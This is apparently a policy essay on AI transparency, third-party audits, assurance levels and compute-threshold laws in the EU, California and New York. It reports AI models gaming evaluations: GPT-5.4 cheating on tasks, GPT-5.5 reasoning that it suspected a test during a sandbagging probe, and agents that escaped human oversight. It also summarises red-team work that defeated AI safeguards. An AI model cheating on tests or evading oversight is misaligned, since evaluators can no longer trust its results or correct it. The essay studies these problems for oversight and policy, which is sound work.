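In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grades. Scores rose by about 5 per cent where display was compulsory, and they also rose where it was voluntary. Customers began to respond to hygiene, and clean restaurants gained revenue relative to dirty ones. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. The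 fall in admissions was the most important result, because scores might have risen partly because inspectors who knew the grade would hang in the window were generous to restaurants just short of an A.

Later work has undermined that result. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the county introduced the cards, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the same method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

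So the grades seem to have changed how restaurants scored and where people ate, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. Diners also had better information than an AI company's customers would. County inspectors graded every restaurant, including those that did not have to post the card, so diners knew that a restaurant with no card on display still had a grade and that the owner had not made up a posted one. By contrast, most of the results in the Astra card come from OpenAI's own staff.

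### Do people infer the worst?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the third assumption in a laboratory. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. People played 45 rounds with changing partners.

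The rules of the game guaranteed the first two assumptions, since revealing the number was free, any number revealed had to be the true one, and the guesser knew that the other player had seen it. If guessers had also inferred the worst from silence, they would have treated it as a 1, and everybody with a higher number would have revealed it.

In fact, players revealed high numbers and tended to hide low ones, and guessers responded to silence with guesses that were too high on average, which rewarded players for hiding low numbers. If guessers respond to silence with a guess of 2, for instance, a player holding a 1 gains by hiding it, and a player holding a 2 has no reason to reveal it. The players came much closer to the theory when the experimenters told them the true number after every round, which taught the guessers to be more suspicious of silence.

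Buyers of AI models rarely get that kind of feedback. When a company leaves out a test result, its customers may never find out what it was. The best reply for advocates of disclosure is that not every buyer has to be suspicious, as long as someone with an audience is. Mowshowitz tells his readers what is new and important in OpenAI's system cards, and a large corporate customer can ask a developer about a missing test before signing a contract. This reply is plausible for well-known models with many expert readers, but much weaker for a little-known developer whose documentation nobody reads.

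### A shared format for disclosure

Omissions are easier to notice when every company answers the same questions. The main international attempt at a common set of questions is the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. This questionnaire is based on the eleven actions in a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023. Companies describe how they identify and manage risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes their answers.

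The first round produced 25 reports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that committed to taking part, along with Japanese firms such as NEC and NTT.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that the format can elicit both specific and very general answers. OpenAI reports that before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages. On measuring risk, the company writes that it uses both quantitative and qualitative measures, and refers readers to its system cards for some of them. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, it answered only "yes".

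The answers are general partly because the questions are about the organisation as a whole. A reader can learn how OpenAI arranges its testing, but would need a system card to find out whether a particular model can discover unknown security flaws. The framework is therefore more useful for comparing companies' practices than for deciding which models need attention.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version. According to OECD (2026), it should broaden participation, especially among small and medium-sized enterprises. Companies can now submit reports at any time, and those that did so by 1 September 2026 will feature in the OECD's next review. More reports from small firms would give the OECD a fuller picture of the industry, but it would still learn little about a frontier developer that preferred not to report, because it can only invite companies to take part.

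### Who holds this view

Few prominent organisations argue that voluntary disclosure is enough by itself. The US government came closest to this approach in 2026, when it relied mostly on commitments from companies, but its agreement with six of them also provides for outside audits.

OpenAI strongly supports disclosure but wants other measures too. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what anyone who evaluates a frontier model should reveal: the system they tested, the tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the resources available and how they checked the results. This would make the numbers in system cards much easier to compare. OpenAI also asks for "a durable U.S. framework" and a stronger government testing centre, and it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria that outsiders can use to check whether companies meet agreed standards.

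Independent readers can value disclosure without relying on it for safety. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed the company's self-improvement threshold when it could have avoided the subject, but he doubts that the precautions it took in response would be sufficient if they were needed.

The 2025 California policy report supports much of the case. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust, and help consumers and future policymakers make better decisions. They especially want more information about where companies get their data, how they keep their models safe and secure, how they test them before release, and what happens once people use them.

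They disagree with the advocates about whether disclosure should be voluntary. They found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces companies to reveal what they know. Their "trust but verify" approach begins by requiring companies to publish information to standards that policymakers set. They would also protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and create a system for reporting harm after release.

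They also do not expect disclosure to make thresholds unnecessary. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and list disclosure requirements first among the measures that a threshold might trigger.

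## The case for third-party evaluation and audit

Even a long and honest account of a model can leave readers to take the company's most important claims on trust. Suppose a company states that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. Readers cannot check this without a full description of the filter, which would also help attackers get around it. They cannot judge the filter from the model's training compute either. Advocates of third-party evaluation conclude that someone outside the company has to examine the filter in confidence and report on it.

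Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for third-party evaluation and audit. Some of them have an interest in the conclusion, because the co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, organizations that evaluate AI models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy work, launched AVERI, a non-profit that calls for independent audits of the leading AI companies, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank than to an auditing firm, although it plans some pilot audits.

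### Vouching for what the public cannot see

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should keep model weights, security arrangements and customers' data secret, and that much of the rest would mean little to anyone but an expert. But they also distrust companies' assurances about their own work, because safety teams come under pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading a company's confidential records and publishing an opinion on its accounts, so investors can use the opinion without seeing the records.

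METR has already done something similar for AI on a small scale. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, METR reviewed its methods and evidence. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

Audits could also address a weakness in the case for voluntary disclosure. Grossman and Milgrom argue that buyers will take a firm's silence as bad news, but this assumes that buyers can verify what the firm does disclose. If they cannot, a careless developer can make the same claims about its safeguards as a careful one while spending less. Audits would make false claims riskier, and customers would have more reason to suspect a developer that refused to be audited.

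An auditor can also look beyond the model. A tester who finds a public chatbot safe has learned little about an internal version with fewer restrictions and wider access to the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where a finding is right about the part examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Readers of a system card learn about internal versions only if the company chooses to describe them.

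### An external evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a testing firm whether a new model can carry out long cyberattacks with little human help. The firm must first decide exactly which claim it is testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Each needs a different test. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators to ask at the start which decision the result will inform and what result would change that decision.

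The two sides then sign a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Evaluators must keep OpenAI's information secret, including the work they produce for OpenAI and the terms of the contract. OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators, and the payment does not depend on what they find.

The developer next supplies a version of the model, and the right version depends on the claim being tested. The firm needs a copy with some safeguards removed to test what the model can do, since refusals would hide its abilities, but needs the safeguards switched on to test whether they work. OpenAI has given both kinds of copy to testers in cybersecurity and biology, and has let several organisations read the model's chain of thought.

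A model on its own only produces text, so the firm has to connect it to a harness, meaning the software and tools that let it run commands, keep track of earlier steps and retry after a failure. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. In OpenAI's cyber exercises, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the record of a long task while keeping what was relevant. OpenAI now asks anyone who tests its models' capabilities to run them at least once in Codex, its coding agent.

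The firm must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Elicitation depends largely on budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one set of cyber exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. Such a score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A low score may also be less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt costs $50 and one in twenty succeeds, a criminal would pay about $1,000 per success and might consider that cheap. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success along with the success rate.

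Scoring is harder than counting successes, because a model may get credit by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR discounted those successes. Underestimates are also common. A missing file may make a task impossible, or the model may do badly on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate failure by letting it know that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these trials its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

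OpenAI reviews an outside evaluator's report for accuracy and confidentiality and must approve it before the evaluator can publish. The public usually gets a summary in the system card and sometimes a fuller report from the evaluator, such as METR's on GPT-5. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors, but would put the companies' objections on record so that readers could see how the auditor answered them. Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and ways of defeating safeguards.

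Finally, the developer decides how to respond to the results, and may strengthen a safeguard, delay the launch or release the model unchanged. Under current voluntary arrangements, the evaluator cannot veto that decision and often has only days or weeks to do the work.

### Flaws found and fixed

Some of the best evidence that third-party evaluation improves safety comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described flaws that these bodies had found in their products.

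AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf and was released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its filters, changed how it enforced its policies, and closed gaps that could let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

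By the end of testing, AISI could still find attacks that defeated the whole system, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and would probably have caught and banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that detect attempts to misuse its models, and the two institutes tested several of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found one method of disguising harmful conversations that worked very widely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that method.

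CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it made its most striking discovery by attacking the product after release. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

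Outsiders can also improve a company's tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate what a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its experiment. The company changed the training process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

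The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and the government bodies support them only briefly. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, refers to "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work, and AISI welcomed both companies' accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The UK government also says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI helps companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use. Everyone involved has a reason to call the work a success. Anthropic says testers found flaws both before and after release but doesn't date each one, so it is hard to tell how many fixes came in time. Still, a few examples are enough to show that outsiders can find serious flaws that a well-funded company has missed, though not how many the outsiders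 missed too.

This access depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, so the institute missed its chance to influence the safeguards before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Britain did not require such tests, although an official had told Parliament in July that legislation might follow (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

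### Four levels of assurance

The claim that "independent experts tested the model" could describe three weeks of questions or three years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are those they thought possible as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can find | What she still has to assume | Length and cost | Feasible |
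|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | The company's statements about itself are true | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | The areas she sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving her | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
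| 3. High | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4. Very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

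An auditor checking the earlier claim, that a model cannot reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, could report more at each level. At level 1, she can report that she found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of testing. At level 2, she can rerun some of the company's own tests, interview its staff, and confirm that it followed its release procedure and that the model she tested is the one customers use. At level 3, she can examine any system or decision in the company, so she can report that it has no large, undisclosed model with the same ability. Level 4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat. Several teams of auditors would make unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering, which might be enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

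Level 2 would do the most to address selective disclosure, because an auditor who has seen the unpublished results can tell whether the published ones are a fair sample, which no reader of a system card can do.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because even the closest collaborations they knew of between companies and independent evaluators were narrow. Evaluators had tested models with ordinary access, read a few internal documents and taken the company's word for much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. AISI's work with OpenAI lasted months and went deeper in some respects, but it covered one set of safeguards, whereas a level 2 audit would also examine the company's practices more broadly.

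The audit levels that were feasible in early 2026 therefore work best on companies that make honest mistakes. Even after more than a century of practice, financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. A dishonest AI developer could probably pass a level 1 audit by hiding its worst model.

### Why the higher levels are out of reach

An auditor who has studied everything a company gave her still cannot tell whether something is missing. An employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature for an afternoon, and leave little trace. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who report such acts, and keeping records of how the company uses its computing power.

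An auditor can check a company's compute accounts by subtracting the recorded use from what its chips could have performed. Suppose the chips could have performed 10^27 operations in a year, and the records account for 9 × 10^26 of them. The remaining 10^26 would be enough for a secret training run as large as the old American threshold. The auditor would want to know what happened to them, and would also need a way to prove that the recorded jobs were what the company claimed. Researchers have not yet made such proofs practical for frontier models.

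This part of the proposal weakens the idea that audits could make compute figures unnecessary. A sample conclusion for level 3 is that the company has had no undisclosed training runs above "the agreed threshold". To rule out hidden models, an auditor must measure compute and choose a size below which she will not look.

Secrecy causes a second difficulty. The information that would convince an auditor is often what a company most wants to protect. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. A pilot in August 2026 made some progress on this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test on Google's computers in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. AVERI ran one evaluation and Singapore's AI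 safety institute ran another, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Earlier trials of this technique had used only small models that were not in commercial use, so the pilot was an advance. But it used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. And because the method protects the secrecy of a test that both sides have agreed to hold, it would not reveal a model the company never mentioned.

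The higher levels also require constant monitoring, because a company can change a model or its safeguards within minutes. One simple solution is to place auditors permanently inside the company, as US regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants.

### Who decides what to examine

Developers also praise outside testing but describe a more modest role for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, says outsiders can confirm that a company carried out its own assessment properly, test its conclusions by other methods, or supply expertise and staff that it lacks. The Forum adds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Auditors would agree, and Brundage and colleagues use almost the same words about auditing.

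The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree about who should set the scope of an assessment. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be most informative, and share only the minimum information necessary. The Forum even allows a company's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues consider an internal audit department, on its own, too close to the company to provide credible assurance. They want auditors to choose their own measures and widen an inquiry when they find something worrying. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

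OpenAI falls between the two. It lets independent laboratories use their own methods, and its 2026 guidance urges them to try hard to draw out a model's abilities. But that freedom is less useful when someone else chooses what the laboratories examine, because they cannot report on what they are not shown.

There is a reasonable argument for letting developers set the scope, since they know where their models are weakest and few outsiders have the skill and security arrangements to handle a dangerous model. AISI's success depended on inside information about OpenAI's safeguards. This arrangement suits a company that wants to find its own faults, but it is much less suitable for telling the public whether to trust the company, because the company would leave out the faults it most wants to hide.

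### What an audit cannot supply

Auditors have few substantive standards to apply to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had followed its policy even if that policy permitted nearly anything. The six companies in the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire outside auditors, and their audits will be more useful if someone first decides what the auditors should check.

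Somebody also has to decide which companies to audit. A training run of 10^23 operations would have cost about $70,000 in computing power at Heim and Koessler's estimated 2024 prices. Even the cheapest level 1 audit would cost more than four times as much, and a university could hardly afford one for every model it trained. There are also few people to do the work. In early 2026, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI.

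Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best, as measured by a broad set of benchmarks. This cutoff tracks capability more closely than compute does, and it rises as the best models improve. It is still a threshold, though, and they concede that cruder measures such as computing power are often easier to administer. They suggest that governments that decide to require audits could use the same thresholds that already trigger transparency rules.

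## The case for mandatory disclosure and evaluation above a threshold

The fourth position adopts the suggestion that governments could use their existing thresholds to decide whom to audit. On this view, a law should combine thresholds, disclosure and third-party evaluation. Developers above the threshold would have to publish what they know about their models' dangers, and outsiders would check whether it is true.

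The main argument for keeping the threshold is that an audit law cannot work without one:

1. A law that requires audits has to settle which developers need one.
2. It can require audits of every developer, let an official pick developers one at a time, or describe in general terms whom it covers.
3. Auditing every developer would cost far too much, and there are too few auditors.
4. An official who picks developers one at a time has to know which are dangerous, and that is largely what the audits are meant to find out.
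5. A general description that developers can apply to themselves is a threshold.
6. So an audit law needs a threshold.

The claim about officials is the weakest part of the argument, because an official could learn of a dangerous model from a system card, a whistleblower or an accident and order an audit without using a numerical threshold. The European Commission can already designate models this way, but it uses the power to add models that the compute threshold missed. A law that relied on designation alone would give developers little notice and no way to predict whether it covered them, and officials would often hear of a model only after its release. The argument therefore holds for any law meant to prevent harm.

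It does not show that the threshold must be based on compute, or that the number must stay the same.

### A threshold measured in months

Brundage and colleagues would prefer to avoid compute, but their proposal still needs a cutoff, which they set at the performance of the best model a year earlier. If the best model today scores 150 on a broad set of benchmarks and the best model a year ago scored 130, every general-purpose model that scores at least 130 is at the frontier, however much compute its developer used.

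Somebody still has to choose the benchmarks, run them on every plausible model and defend the choice of twelve months over six or eighteen. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also makes the number of developers facing an audit depend on the pace of progress. If the best score rose by 2 points in a year, the threshold would be 2 points below the best model and would cover very few developers. If it rose by 40 points, the threshold would cover many more, even if the models were just as dangerous in both cases.

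In an appendix on what should trigger an audit, Brundage and colleagues point out that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field and still score badly on general benchmarks. They suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an audit, and letting expert regulators quickly exempt companies caught by mistake.

Leaving audits to the market would still require a threshold. An insurer that wanted its clients audited would have to state in its standard policy which clients need an audit, and Brundage and colleagues advise both insurers and legislators to make sure they can change the threshold later.

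The threshold also affects how good the audits are. If it is too low, hundreds of companies will need audits at once, and auditors will have a reason to produce cheap, shallow ones. A high threshold lets a small profession concentrate on a few companies.

### Why make it compulsory?

Audits could stay voluntary even with a threshold, as they are under the White House accord. The main argument for making them mandatory is competition. If an audit costs $1 million and delays a launch by six weeks, a developer that agrees to one falls six weeks behind any rival that refuses. Brundage and colleagues warn that when only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public is still exposed to the most careless companies. If every developer above the threshold must be audited, none gains an advantage by refusing.

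Participation in outside evaluation was uneven in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues, writing that month, knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

California lawmakers gave a similar reason for mandatory disclosure. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they credit the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but conclude that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

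Compulsory disclosure also fixes part of the economic argument for voluntary disclosure. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works only if buyers know that a silent firm has information to hide. SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarise their risk assessments at each release, so a developer that omits the summary breaks the law, and readers no longer have to guess what the omission means.

### Three laws compared

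The EU, California and New York have all combined a compute threshold with compulsory disclosure. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 training operations; the heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
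| Disclosure owed | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; documentation; reports of serious incidents | Public safety framework; public report on each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state; incident reports within 15 days | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, and a filing on ownership and contacts every two years |
| Outside evaluation required? | Not by the Act; the voluntary Code of Practice requires it, with exceptions | No, but large developers must describe how they use third parties | No, but large developers must describe how they use third parties |
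| Regulator's powers | Evaluate models, appoint experts and demand access; request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Receive reports; the attorney general can sue | Receive reports and add reporting duties; the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
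| How the trigger is revised | The Commission amends it by delegated act | A state agency recommends changes every year from 2027; the legislature decides | A new state office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028; the legislature decides |

### Who is covered

The two American laws classify developers by both training compute and revenue. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $200 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It must report serious incidents and publish a short report on the model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments, because those duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeds $500 million. The main civil penalties in both laws also apply only to large developers, so the start-up risks little if it neglects its duties.

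Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which Heim and Koessler advised against. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore crosses the American threshold, but it would fall below if only pre-training counted.

The EU's approach is more flexible. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 2026), the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. In an earlier guide, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission described the threshold as meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then developed.

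California's legislature decides on any changes itself, but it told the state's Department of Technology what to consider when recommending them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how complicated it is to work this out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. A capability test does worse, so it would have to be much better at finding dangerous models to compensate.

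### Who has to test the model

None of the three laws requires an outside evaluator to test every model above the threshold. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, but providers can have their own staff do this.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must have independent external evaluators test their models, including after release. A signatory may skip external evaluation in two main cases, when it cannot find a qualified evaluator or when a new model meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

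The exception for a shortage of evaluators is reasonable, since a company cannot hire experts who don't exist. But it makes the rule weakest when evaluators are scarcest, and it rewards companies for not looking very hard for them. Brundage and colleagues note that the shortage may limit how far the rule applies.

Companies may also decline to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most relevant providers have signed, but in January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying, while a signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Brundage and colleagues call this legal advantage a presumption of conformity, but Article 55 gives that stronger protection only to companies that follow a harmonised European standard.

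California's law requires less. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report the extent of their involvement with each new model. A company could comply by stating that it uses none. New York's final law has the same gap, although earlier drafts required third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

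Advocates of this position want both disclosure and outside evaluation to be compulsory above a threshold. None of these laws fully requires both yet, though the EU's comes closest.

### What regulators can do about a dangerous model

The EU also gives its regulator the strongest powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do so. It can evaluate any general-purpose model if documents don't establish whether the provider is complying with the Act. But it can investigate systemic risks only in models that have crossed the threshold or that the Commission has designated. The threshold therefore limits the regulator's powers as well as the developer's duties.

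*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and the machines that host it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request safeguards, or to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

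These powers do not turn the compute threshold into a limit, because the Commission can stop a release only for reasons specific to that model. This supports the view that the instruments are complements, since the regulator uses the crude threshold to identify models that need attention and better evidence to decide what to do about them.

The Commission's powers came into force on 2 August 2026 and apply to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

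California and New York can do much less before harm occurs. Neither law lets officials inspect a model or block its release. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in New York, but it covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer could comply with every rule in both states and still release a model that its own safety team considered dangerous, as long as its framework allowed the release.

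The state laws turn large developers' voluntary commitments into enforceable ones. A large developer that fails to comply with its published framework violates the law, even if no other law required the safeguard in question. Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is easier to obey.

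The fines are not large either. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and refusing the Commission access to a model is itself an offence. California's maximum of $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement. Fines this small work mainly through publicity, or by giving a company's lawyers an argument against carelessness.

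### The proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a federal law that would go further than either state. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

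The negotiators were the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

A duty of care is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but the bill would apply only to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and someone would have to turn that phrase into a test developers could apply. The negotiators would face the same choice between compute, benchmarks and designation as everyone else.

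On 16 September a coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, sent the Senate its own minimum conditions. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, asks for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by companies, compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that sets a minimum states are free to exceed.

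The signatories argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and cite that summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight. Under both state laws, an auditor could only check a company against the framework it wrote for itself, and the signatories' demand for government standards addresses that gap. But they do not define an advanced model, so Congress would still have to choose a threshold even if it granted everything they asked for.

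By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that no committee would act before the November election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz added that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. As of early December 2026, that session has about a month left.

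### Cost and quality

Critics of compulsory audits worry first about cost, but how serious this is depends on the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cheapest level of audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, would add less than 1 per cent. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same audit would add 4 to 9 per cent. The best answer to the objection about cost is that the threshold spares smaller developers this expense. The figures also support a higher threshold for audits than for disclosure.

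Brundage and colleagues accept that the burden of an audit depends as much on how strict the standards are as on the price of checking them, and that some start-ups might abandon a product because they could not manage even a basic audit.

A second worry is that audits will become a checkbox exercise. Making them mandatory could worsen this, because a company that needs a certificate to stay in business has a reason to hire the most lenient auditor it can find. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They propose a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They also consider having insurers or regulators pay for audits, but recommend no particular scheme because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. These proposals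 are plausible but largely untested, and they would be hard to carry out without government standards, since a supervisor needs some way to tell a bad audit from a good one.

### Do regulators know enough?

Governments may lack the experts to run such a system. In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a yearly budget of £66 million, and its American counterpart had far less. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York is placing its new office in the department that regulates financial services. Neither agency has much experience examining AI models.

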